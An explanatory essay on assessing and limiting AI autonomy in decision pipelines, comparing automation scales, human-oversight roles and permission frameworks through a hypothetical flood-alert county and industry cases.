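# How Much Autonomy to Give an AI System in a Decision Process: Assessing and Limiting It Before Deployment

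## Decision pipelines and the parts that can be handed to a machine

The autonomy of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the extent to which people have set it up to operate without human involvement. A hospital that uses AI only to point out unusual test results gives it very little autonomy, while a bank that lets software refuse card payments with no employee watching gives it much more. Any organisation that uses AI in a decision has to decide which steps the system performs, which it only advises on, and who can stop it.

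Engineers faced this problem decades ago in cockpits and industrial plants, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. Machines can now do a wider range of tasks. Software that once raised an alarm can now also read the reports behind the alarm, draft a response and, given the right access, carry it out.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a system's autonomy need not rise with its ability, because developers can hold its abilities fixed and still choose how independently it works. A very able system has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a small, well-defined task. An organisation therefore chooses how much autonomy to give a system, and can choose badly.

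### Four stages of a decision

To say what a machine should do in a decision, one first has to take the decision apart. A decision pipeline is the sequence from gathering information, through analysis and the choice of an option, to carrying it out. The usual way of dividing it comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who sorted the work that automation can take over into four kinds:

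1. Information acquisition: collecting and filtering data about the situation.
2. Information analysis: combining those data into an assessment of what is happening or is about to happen.
3. Decision selection: choosing what to do about it.
4. Action implementation: doing it.

Hospital care has examples of all four. Software can monitor a patient's readings and flag an abnormal one. It can infer a diagnosis from the symptoms and recommend a treatment based on that diagnosis. An automated infusion pump can then deliver the drug. A hospital might automate all of these steps or any one of them.

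Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, largely independently of the others. A system might make the diagnosis automatically and leave the physician to choose the treatment, or choose the treatment automatically after the physician makes the diagnosis. A system's autonomy therefore has to be described stage by stage. Sometimes two systems can't be ranked by overall autonomy without deciding how much weight to give each stage, as when one does the entire diagnosis and leaves treatment to the physician, while another does half of each. This is one difficulty with any single numbered scale of autonomy.

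A single stage can also be partly automated. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, which it says is the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of an electricity transmission operator. Most such tools recommend one remedy for the engineer to accept or reject, while GridOptions presents evidence for and against a range of remedies. It does much of the third stage, the search for options worth considering, and leaves the choice to a person.

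The four-stage model leaves open how much to automate each stage. Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed judging a level of automation first by its effect on the performance of the people who work with the machine, and only then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. They argued that choosing well what to automate matters because automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work, as well as taking tasks away.

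### A county and its river

A hypothetical county on a river that floods has an AI system whose tasks match the four stages one for one. The system reads the river gauges, forecasts flooding, proposes which zones to evacuate and, if the county allows it, sends the evacuation alert to residents' phones.

Two bodies could use this system. A standing flood committee meets months before the wet season and sets rules, such as the river height at which a given zone must be evacuated. The emergency operations centre, the team that coordinates the county's emergency response, works on the night of the flood.

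| Stage | For the flood committee, months ahead | For the emergency operations centre, on the night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information acquisition | Collects past gauge records and maps | Reads the gauges every few minutes |
| Information analysis | Estimates which zones flood at which river height | Forecasts which zones will flood in the coming hours |
| Decision selection | Proposes an evacuation rule for each zone | Proposes which zones to evacuate now |
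| Action implementation | Nothing: the committee votes on the rule | Could send the alert |

The software may be identical in both columns, but the columns differ in their delivery arrangement, meaning the organisational setting through which an AI output reaches a decision. That difference changes how a mistake does harm. A bad estimate given to the committee can sit in a draft for weeks, where somebody may catch it. If nobody does, it becomes a rule and misdirects every evacuation until the committee changes it. A bad forecast in the operations centre affects one night, but it may put families on a flooding road within the hour.

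Air traffic management has a real version of this split. As Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it, strategic planning runs from years to months before a flight, a middle phase from days to hours before it, and tactical control while the aircraft is in the air. Some automated tools balance traffic and controllers' workload up to seven days ahead, which gives planners ample time to review a recommendation. A controller with two aircraft converging has no such margin. (Whether the planners use their time well is a separate matter.)

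### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Besides the stages of the work, a decision process can be described by the role people play in it. The European Commission, in its 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, names three approaches to human oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) gives the usual short definitions. A human in the loop is an active part of the system's operating cycle, a human on the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary, and a human in command determines the system's high-level functioning. The human is out of the loop when the system runs without direct human input or intervention.

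"Active part" and "when necessary" can be interpreted in many ways. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace them with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces a decision by default but they can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

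On the county duty officer's screen, an approval gate and a veto look similar. Suppose the system has drafted an alert for three zones. With an approval gate, the system must stop until a person consents, so the alert waits for the officer's click. With a veto, the alert goes out in ten minutes unless she cancels it. If she is on the telephone to the fire service and misses the message, residents get no alert under the gate, but under the veto they get one whether or not the forecast behind it was any good. Baum and Laux object that an influential older scale of automation places these two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if a veto were only slightly more automated than an approval gate. They seem right, because switching from one to the other reverses what happens when the officer doesn't respond.

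Under Baum and Laux's test, a compulsory sign-off is a gate however routine it has become, so a clerk who approves everything unread is still in the loop. Whether such a clerk protects anyone is a separate question. The test also depends on whether a supervisor can stop an output before it takes effect. A supervisor who reviews the weekend's alerts on Monday can improve next weekend's but cannot recall those that have already reached people's phones. If the system holds its alerts until the Monday review, the supervisor can still stop each one, and Baum and Laux count that as live supervision with a delay.

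"In command" is the loosest of the terms. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, define it as ultimate human authority over the system, but their example is a researcher who reviews an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial and then approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. If the trial cannot proceed without that approval, the researcher is in the loop on Baum and Laux's test. Their example of a human on the loop also mixes roles. An AI system processes most reports of non-serious side effects by itself and flags those it cannot handle, such as those whose seriousness is in doubt. The flagged reports cannot proceed without a person, so that person is in the loop. For the other reports, a person is on the loop only if someone monitors the system's work, because a mistake the system does not flag will not otherwise reach anyone.

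The reading in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* is more useful because it identifies a role that the other two terms don't cover. A person or body in command, such as the flood committee, decides what the system is for, within what limits it runs, and whether it runs at all. Baum and Laux describe a similar role, which they call anticipatory: people set boundaries before the system operates, then inspect how it behaves and revise them. They insist on the revision. A limit that nobody can revisit during the system's life is merely part of its design. So a committee that fixes an evacuation threshold exercises control over the system if it meets every spring to compare the threshold with the past year's floods, but not if it disbands after setting it.

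One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of an automated car. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, which the car makes only when the driver confirms, and on the loop for routing, which the car does itself unless the driver overrides it. Emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, although the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The county's duty officer could likewise be in the loop for the alert and on the loop for the forecast, which updates by itself unless she strikes out a faulty gauge. She would have no part in the gauge readings. A buyer learns little from a vendor's assurance that there is "a human in the loop" unless the vendor says for which decision.

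### What an AI agent adds

The county's system as described so far could be a fixed model, which runs the same calculation on readings from the same gauges to produce a forecast. Many newer products are AI agents. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define an agent as a system that receives a task in natural language and carries out a sequence of actions to accomplish it, with a language model determining the actions, their order and their number while the system is running. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent's working cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

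*A Survey on Agent Workflow* (2025) describes a workflow, by contrast, as tasks that occur in a particular order. A language model may carry out the steps, but it follows a process that someone set beforehand. Feng and colleagues define an agent more broadly, as any compound software system that includes an AI model and takes actions in an environment, which would include many fixed workflows. The narrower definition is better for decisions about delegation because it isolates what is new about agents, their ability to choose their own intermediate steps.

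Suppose the county replaces its fixed model with an agent and asks it to prepare an evacuation proposal for tonight. On one run, the agent reads the gauges, runs the forecast and drafts the proposal. On another, it finds that an upstream gauge has stopped reporting, looks up a neighbouring county's readings, runs the forecast twice, and emails the dam operator to ask about planned water releases. Nobody at the county specified those steps. The four-stage model puts action last, but the agent acted during the first stage, when it sent an email to collect information. A county that meant to hand over only acquisition and analysis may therefore have handed over some power to act as well. How much power depends on what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the action space, meaning the tools, permissions and other systems within the agent's reach.

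Kaptein and colleagues also point out that steps which are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. Reading a customer database is harmless, and so is sending an email, but emailing an outsider straight after reading the database may leak data, and inspecting either step alone will not reveal the leak. They have seen tasks take anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands. Because the same task can take a different path on each run, there is no single behaviour to verify in advance. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. This part of the argument hardly needs any, since it follows from what an agent is, but only evidence from working systems could settle how often such sequences cause real trouble.

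The county has three questions to answer before the rains. How much should it delegate at each stage, and is the answer the same for the committee and the operations centre? How will it enforce that limit, given that a written rule against sending alerts will not stop a system that has the password to the alert service? And how can it know beforehand that its choice is sound, when serious floods are rare and the agent may not take the same steps each time?

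## Scales of autonomy and what they measure

An autonomy level is a step on a scale of how much of a decision a system performs without a person. Researchers have proposed such scales since the end of the 1950s, and *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* compares them. The three that matter most for the county are a 1978 scale, on which much of the later literature builds, and two recent scales for AI agents. All three use small whole numbers, but the numbers aren't interchangeable because the scales measure different things. The same flood system can rank at the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

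### Ten levels for a single choice

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. It is best known in the form that Parasuraman and colleagues gave it in 2000:

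1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer cuts the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts, then always tells the person.
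8. The computer acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The scale measures the machine's share of one choice in three different ways. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the options. Levels 5 and 6, the neighbouring steps that Baum and Laux object to, differ in what happens if the person does nothing: at the approval gate (5) the computer doesn't act, and at the veto (6) it does. From level 7 up, the computer acts without waiting for anyone, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the person afterwards.

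The list does not cover gathering or analyzing information, so a system that reads every river gauge and forecasts the flood perfectly, but does not propose an evacuation, is at level 1.

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) also adopted a one-dimensional scale for cars, with six levels that *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) summarises. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car can handle one function, such as steering, and at level 2 the driver can take hands and feet off the controls at the same time. At level 3 the driver hands safety-critical functions to the car in certain conditions. At level 4 the car performs all of those functions itself, but only in certain areas and weather, and at level 5 it can do so wherever a human could drive.

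### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues rank an agent by what it leaves for its user to do. To illustrate the levels, they keep the agent and the request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States fixed, and change only the user's role.

At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the work herself, and the agent suggests a search query or summarises a page when she wants it. At level 2 she is a collaborator. She and the agent share a plan and divide the tasks, and she can take over the agent's work at any point. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent does the planning and most of the work, and asks for her expertise and preferences. She can ask for changes but may be unable to take control. At level 4 she is an approver. The agent contacts her only when it gets stuck, needs something like a password, or reaches an action that requires her consent.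 At level 5 she is an observer, who can read the activity log and switch the agent off.

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent stops to ask the user something at both. Feng and colleagues separate them by the kind of question. When writing a report, for example, a level 3 agent asks the user what she wants from it, while a level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks her to confirm it.

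An organisation that uses this scale as a limit has to add that the user is human. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and they allow that to be another AI system. An agent that sends every consequential action to a second agent for approval could therefore sit at level 4 with no person involved. The level also depends on how the agent and the user produce the output, not on how the output is used. All five versions of the example end in the same report, and each version's level would stay the same whether the report was filed away or published.

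### Five levels of permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from the oil company ExxonMobil, presents the most recent of the three scales. The scale ranks what an organisation authorises an agent to do, regardless of what the agent is able to do. It ties each level to accountability, so an agent should not operate at a higher level than the organisation is prepared to answer for.

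| Level | The person's part | What the agent may do | What a failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1, "hands on" | Calls the agent for each task | Carry out one bounded task when called | An error in one task, which the caller corrects |
| A2, "instructions on" | Gives instructions and makes the decisions | Recommend, analyse or propose | Bad advice that worsens a human decision |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Carry out several steps, if each action has approval, is reversible or comes with another safeguard | An unwanted action, which supervision and reversal can limit |
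| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and constraints beforehand and handles exceptions | Carry out open-ended work within those constraints, including irreversible actions | A mistake in the design or the specification |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policies and boundaries beforehand | Make and carry out decisions within the policy, with no human intervention | A breakdown of governance or accountability |

Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. Unlike the other two scales, theirs accounts for whether people can undo an action. An agent that commits changes to a code repository can qualify as reversible, they write, because the repository keeps the earlier version, but an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant can't.

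Despite their numbering, the levels are not neatly ordered. An A1 agent may act when a person calls it, whereas an A2 agent may only advise. Moving from A1 to A2 therefore increases the agent's role in reasoning but may reduce its role in taking action.

A companion scale ranks technical ability. A C1 system recognises patterns, and a C2 system reasons well enough to help a person decide. A C3 system can plan, use software tools and complete tasks that people define. A C4 system can carry out open-ended work when given only a goal, and a C5 system can run an entire operation. A system's level on this scale limits how much permission it makes sense to give it, so a C2 system can have A2 at most.

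Zheng and colleagues criticize the five user roles for offering no way to assess what an agent can do or what harm might follow from a given level of autonomy. This is accurate, but Feng and colleagues wrote the roles to help developers choose how an agent and its user should interact, and a developer can make that choice before anyone has assessed the harm.

### Three flood systems on three scales

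Suppose the county is considering three versions of its system. All three collect the data, forecast the flood and choose the zones without consulting the duty officer, who can only switch the system off during that work. The first version then gives her a map of the zones it proposes to evacuate, and she decides what to do. The second sends an alert to those zones unless she vetoes it within ten minutes. The third sends the alert at once, then tells her. None of the three papers discusses a flood system, so the placements below apply their definitions to a new case.

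| Version | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts a map | 4: suggests one option | 5: user as observer | A2: advice only |
| Sends the alert unless vetoed within ten minutes | 6: limited time for a veto | Between 4 and 5 | A3 if the veto counts as a safeguard, otherwise A4 |
| Sends the alert at once | 7: acts, then informs | 5: user as observer | A4, or A5 if the county has delegated the whole decision to evacuate |

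The scales differ most on the map. It is at the top of the scale of user roles because the officer has no part in making it, but one step from the bottom of the scale of permissions because nothing happens unless she acts on it. Both placements are correct, but the scale of user roles rates a map she may never open at 5, the same as an alert that reaches every phone in the valley. A county that banned everything above level 3 on that scale would lose a useful map that the officer was always free to ignore.

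The veto is hard to place on two of the scales. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an approver must consent to consequential actions, while an observer has only an off-switch. The officer falls between the two, because she can stop one alert while the system keeps running, but alerts don't need her consent. On the permissions scale, the level depends on what the county accepts as a safeguard. Nobody can recall an alert, so the only safeguard that could justify A3 is the ten-minute window. That window protects residents only if somebody is watching, so A4 seems more accurate.

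Sheridan and Verplank's scale assigns level 6 to a system that acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. The level omits much of what matters about the veto, including whether the person has ten minutes or ten seconds to use it.

### Why one number can mislead

Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same scale, because a decision has four stages and a system can do a different amount at each. Suppose the county scores its systems from 0 (manual) to 3 (fully automatic) on information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation, in that order. The map version might score (3, 3, 1, 0), the veto version (3, 3, 2, 2) and the immediate version (3, 3, 3, 3). These three have a clear order because each does at least as much as the one before at every stage and more at some.

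The county could also compare two other products, a forecaster and a planner. The forecaster reads the gauges and predicts the flood by itself but proposes nothing, so it scores (3, 3, 0, 0). The planner leaves most of the gauge reading and forecasting to the officer, then picks the zones for her to approve, so it scores (1, 1, 2, 0). The forecaster is more automated at the first two stages, and the planner is more automated at the third. Adding up the scores gives 6 for the forecaster and 4 for the planner. But if the county decides that choosing and acting matter three times as much as gathering and analysing, the planner ranks higher, with 8 to the forecaster's 6.

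No calculation can determine which of those totals is right, because the scores are only ranks. They show that 2 is more than 1, but not how much more, or how a step in forecasting compares with a step in choosing. A single number for the whole system therefore contains a judgment about which stages matter, and readers can't tell from the number what that judgment was.

A profile, which gives the level at each stage separately, does not hide that judgment. It shows the county that the forecaster plays no part in choosing the zones and that the planner does. It does not show which product has more autonomy overall, but the county rarely needs to know that, because it has to decide whether it is comfortable letting software choose the zones.

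Even a full profile doesn't show how much a system can affect. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent running all day without supervision can still do very little if its only tool is a calculator.

### The dispute over levels as a design tool

Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. This encouraged the hope that designers could look up the best level of automation, which would work only if a level reliably predicted how well people would perform alongside a machine. Sheridan and Verplank had made no such claim, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* states that their paper was never meant to guide design.

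The main evidence that these scales predict performance is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation generally went with better performance in routine conditions and worse performance after the automation failed. The pattern was clearest when automation went from analysing a situation to helping choose a response, which is another reason to distinguish between the stages.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2017), in *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design*, doubt that these results carry over to real control rooms. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared the correlations between the degree of automation and performance in those four with the correlations in their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators. A value of +1 means that performance always improved as automation increased, and −1 that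 it always got worse. For routine performance on the main task, the five values were −0.82, 0, 0, +1 and 0. The +1 came from airline pilots in a full simulator, and the −0.82 from military personnel doing a task outside their expertise. In the nuclear experiment, operators understood the plant's state better as automation increased, whereas the meta-analysis had found the opposite tendency.

Five experiments is a small number, and a zero here means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, so a small experiment could have missed a real effect. The nuclear results were also unpublished at the time. Still, the comparison shows that the predictions have little support in complex work, which is reason enough for a designer not to rely on them there. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may hold for simple tasks. The 18 experiments also cannot supply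 the missing weights for the stages, because none compared a pair like the forecaster and the planner.

Jamieson and Skraaning add two cases from industry. A 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had written a strict hierarchy of automation levels into their policies and later given it up. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids on and off independently, and the combinations didn't fit a single ranking. This is the ranking problem from the previous section. In oil drilling, a technical group had spent five or six meetings on levels of automation, but when its speaker asked a workshop in 2014 whether anybody found the idea useful, nobody said yes. The workshop's response is weak evidence, but the airlines' experience is harder to dismiss because they had tried to work with the levels.

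Another complaint is that levels draw attention away from other design questions. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they wanted to know whether the crew should deal with one automated agent or many, and whether a single operator or the whole crew should interact with the automation. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels. The flood county has the same difficulty, because a map can have the same level on all three scales whether it goes to one tired duty officer or a committee of nine.

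Shneiderman objects to putting human control and automation at opposite ends of one scale, because that implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He proposes measuring them separately. An airbag has high automation and low human control, since nobody has time to intervene, while riding a bicycle is the reverse. A surgical robot can be high on both, because its automation lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control system relied on one sensor. The manual did not describe the system, and the pilots had not been trained to override it.

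The county could follow this advice with a system that forecasts continuously and redraws the zones whenever the officer changes an assumption. This would give her more automation and more control than a paper map. But each alert would still either wait for her or go out without her, however good the screen is. Shneiderman's objection is therefore strong against giving a whole system a single score, but weaker against assigning a level to a particular action.

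David Kaber, an engineer who has worked on levels of automation since the 1990s, is their best-known defender and also one of their critics. He accepts that experiments on levels have given conflicting results, as Jamieson and Skraaning report, but still finds levels useful and thinks researchers should keep them until they have something better to offer designers. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he treats levels as a basis for conceptual design and calls for detailed descriptions of how people respond to each one. Wickens, one of three researchers who proposed the four-stage model, argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns.

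*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) recounts that designers traditionally gave a task either to the person or to the machine. Intermediate levels offered a way to keep the operator involved. Thinking in levels helps the flood county see options other than sending or not sending the alert.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a tool that predicts badly. Their argument about prediction is stronger, since even Kaber concedes that the results conflict. But a designer can use a scale to describe an arrangement without believing that it predicts anything, and their evidence is a much weaker objection to that use.

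### Using a level in practice

A level is a useful label for a permission. If the county's contract states that alerts go out at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, and a software update changes the button from "approve" to "cancel", the system is now at level 6 and the county has grounds to object. Without the label, the change might pass as a new screen design. If the county's lawyers, engineers and emergency planners all use the same scale, they also have a common set of options to debate.

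Choosing among those options takes information that no scale contains, such as how many people a wrong alert would endanger and how long the officer has to check it. A lower-level system can also be as dangerous as a higher-level one. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same, and conclude that the two carry similar risks.

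The county would do better to describe the arrangement stage by stage and put the number beside the description. For the version with the veto, the entry might read: "The system reads the gauges and forecasts the flood by itself. It chooses the zones, and the duty officer can cancel its choice. If she does not respond within ten minutes, the alert goes out, and nobody can recall it." A council member who has never heard of Sheridan and Verplank could understand this entry well enough to object to its last sentence.

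## Capability, authority and autonomy

Suppose the county sets up the agent with an approval gate, so that it drafts each alert but the duty officer must click "approve" before the alert goes out. Knowing this setup isn't enough to tell whether the agent could send an alert without the click, or whether anyone at the county had the right to set it up this way.

Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. Authority is what an accountable organisation has permitted it to do. Autonomy depends on how people have set the system up. The county's agent may be capable of sending alerts because an engineer left the password to the alert service within its reach, while the county may have given it authority only to draft them. If a contractor switches off the gate during a test and forgets to switch it back on, drafts go out automatically. The agent then has more autonomy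 than authority, even though the county's written policy still describes a system that only drafts.

### What the tools add

Feng and colleagues add a fourth notion, agency, meaning the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action, so the definition doesn't depend on whether software can really intend anything. An agent's tools largely determine how much agency it has. An agent that runs all day without supervision, but has only a calculator as a tool, has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy.

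A single ranking by "independence" would put one of these agents above the other and hide how they differ. The examples also don't show how good either agent is at its work. An excellent language model whose only tool is a calculator can't send email. Feng and colleagues call an agent capable if it does well on benchmark tests, so they need a separate word for what the tools add. Zheng and colleagues count tool use as part of capability, which fits the broader definition used here.

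The distinction gives the county two ways to restrain its agent. It can add approvals, which lowers autonomy, or take away tools, which lowers agency. Removing the alert password protects residents even if the officer approves everything without reading it, but she must then send every alert by hand, including the urgent ones.

### A ceiling, then a choice

Zheng and colleagues separate capability from authority in a two-step procedure. Reviewers first rate what the system can do, from C1 to C5. They then choose a permission level, whose number cannot be higher than that of the capability rating, by considering how much harm the system could do, whether people could reverse its actions, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is unacceptable at one level, they consider a lower one, down to A1, where a person calls the agent for each task. In the rare case where even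 A1 is too risky, the organisation has to redesign the application before deploying it.

The procedure does not set a limit on acceptable risk. ExxonMobil decides this through an existing review process that uses questionnaires and trained risk advisers. An organisation without such a process would have to build one first.

The idea of a ceiling is sound. *Meaningful human control* (2021) states the same principle, that no person or machine should have more authority than ability. But the ceiling works badly for simple machines. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, yet their table limits a C1 system to A1. The calculator agent, if it only does sums, is at C1, and it runs all day without anyone calling it. Similarly, a county might sensibly trust a siren wired to a float in the river to sound by itself, though the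 siren cannot reason at all.

From A1 to A5, the agent depends less on people, and its job also grows from a single task to part of an organisation's operations. Combining these changes is a problem because a weak system is unfit for the larger job but may be fit to do a tiny one alone. An organisation that adopts the table would do better to apply the ceiling to the breadth of the job and decide separately whether a narrow job can run unattended.

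A capability level also describes the kind of work a system can do, not how often it does that work correctly, so a C4 system may still make frequent mistakes.

### Two systems at ExxonMobil

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two systems that their company has deployed. The first repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent passes the work to specialised agents. One locates the gap, another reads the job logs to find the cause, and a third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialised agent is at C3, but the company gives the whole system the higher rating of C4 because together the agents break a goal into steps and pursue it.

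The ceiling was therefore A4, but the company permits only A3. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that depends on the repaired data, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing power, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential repairs. The company also considers A2 workable, but it accepts A3 because staff can check the results against the true data, each specialised agent reasons in only three or four steps, and repairs are reversible. Reversibility is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because staff must notice a bad repair before they can reverse it.

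The second system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. It searches reports and databases, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. The company rates it C3 because it sends each question to one specialised agent along an established route and does not plan open-ended work. The company permits A2, so the system gives recommendations, and the engineers make and carry out every consequential decision.

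The conditions that made supervised action acceptable for the data system are missing here. Engineers have no independent record of the truth to check the outputs against, and interpreting them correctly often takes experience that nobody has written down. Once a crew has installed wrong-sized equipment in a well, nobody can undo the decision. Mistakes could also endanger staff.

Both systems ended up one level below their ceilings, though Zheng and colleagues say that an organisation may use the ceiling itself when it understands and manages the risks well. They conclude that the two deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness in managing risk, but the evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The evidence is the company's own account of two systems, with no error rates and no comparison with the same systems at other levels. The framework is also meant to help different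 reviewers reach consistent conclusions, but Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how much reviewers' judgments vary to future work. The two cases are most useful as worked examples whose reasoning another organisation can follow and dispute.

### Three conditions for deployment

An organisation that has chosen a level of autonomy still has to decide whether to switch the system on. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) sets three conditions for doing so. The organisation must have shown that it has the technical means to support the system. Law, contracts and the organisation's own policy must permit the use. Someone accountable must accept the remaining risk and the arrangements for running the system. Meeting one condition does not show that either of the others is met.

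The county's agent could pass every test, but state law might reserve evacuation orders for the sheriff. If the law allowed automatic alerts, the county might still have no way to cut off the agent's access overnight. Even with legal permission and a way to cut off access, the emergency director could refuse to let the agent send alerts automatically because he thinks one false evacuation in ten years is too many.

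The first condition covers the organisation's ability to test, restrict and run the agent, as well as a capability rating. Cuneo and colleagues describe a fictional bank that wants an assistant to explain accounts and arrange payments that clients approve. The bank's identity checks and payment services already work, but nobody has tested them with the assistant, and the bank has no tests for the assistant's own behaviour. The bank therefore authorises engineering and evaluation, but not deployment.

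Cuneo and colleagues label a control "not yet demonstrated", rather than absent or sufficient, if nobody has evaluated it. This helps prevent an organisation from counting a safeguard as present just because it owns the software for it. They acknowledge that nobody has validated their method empirically, so it may or may not improve decisions. Separating the three conditions is justified without such validation, because the county's examples show how each can fail while the others hold.

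### How free the choice is

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from capability. They are right about how often an agent stops to ask for approval, since a developer can add or remove an approval step without changing the model. It is less clear that the developer can choose what the step achieves.

Their two money-earning agents carry similar risks, even though one of them needs a simple approval. An approval step reduces the risk only if the approver would refuse a bad proposal, and no software setting can guarantee that.

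An approval step can also depend on the agent's capability. At level 4, the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need consent, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. An agent that judges this badly will skip approvals its designers intended and so run with more autonomy than they chose. The county can prevent this for alerts by having the alert service reject any message without the officer's code, but it can't build such a check for consequential actions nobody anticipated.

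Feng and colleagues propose a test of autonomy that does not fully separate autonomy from capability. An evaluator first has the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then adds more human help in each round until the agent succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. Two agents that both ask for help only when stuck could therefore receive different levels, because the one with the better model gets stuck less often.

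The number of available people also limits the choice. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They argue that organisations need to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. If a county has one officer on the night shift, she can't carefully review every request from forty agents, even if they are all set to wait for her approval.

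### Blame without control

An approval step that barely reduces the risk still attaches a person's name to the decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can be blamed when an automated system fails, even if they had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

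One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with its filters, and its designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

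Aviation rules can produce the same result. In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation, even when the autopilot flies most of the route. Under certification standards, the autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. The county's ten-minute veto is similar, because the software counts as working correctly once it has shown the officer the message.

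Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The driver may also have been looking at her phone, so she may have been partly responsible.

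Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Blame went to the software and the manufacturer. Elish notes that investigators had already traced the fault when the accidents became public, and that the technicians could detect the malfunction only through patients' reports of pain. By contrast, the operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to correct it. If knowing about a problem makes operators more likely to be blamed, an extra warning on the duty officer's screen could expose her to more blame without giving her more control.

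Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern in how the American press and public assign blame. The cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, and she does not examine legal liability.

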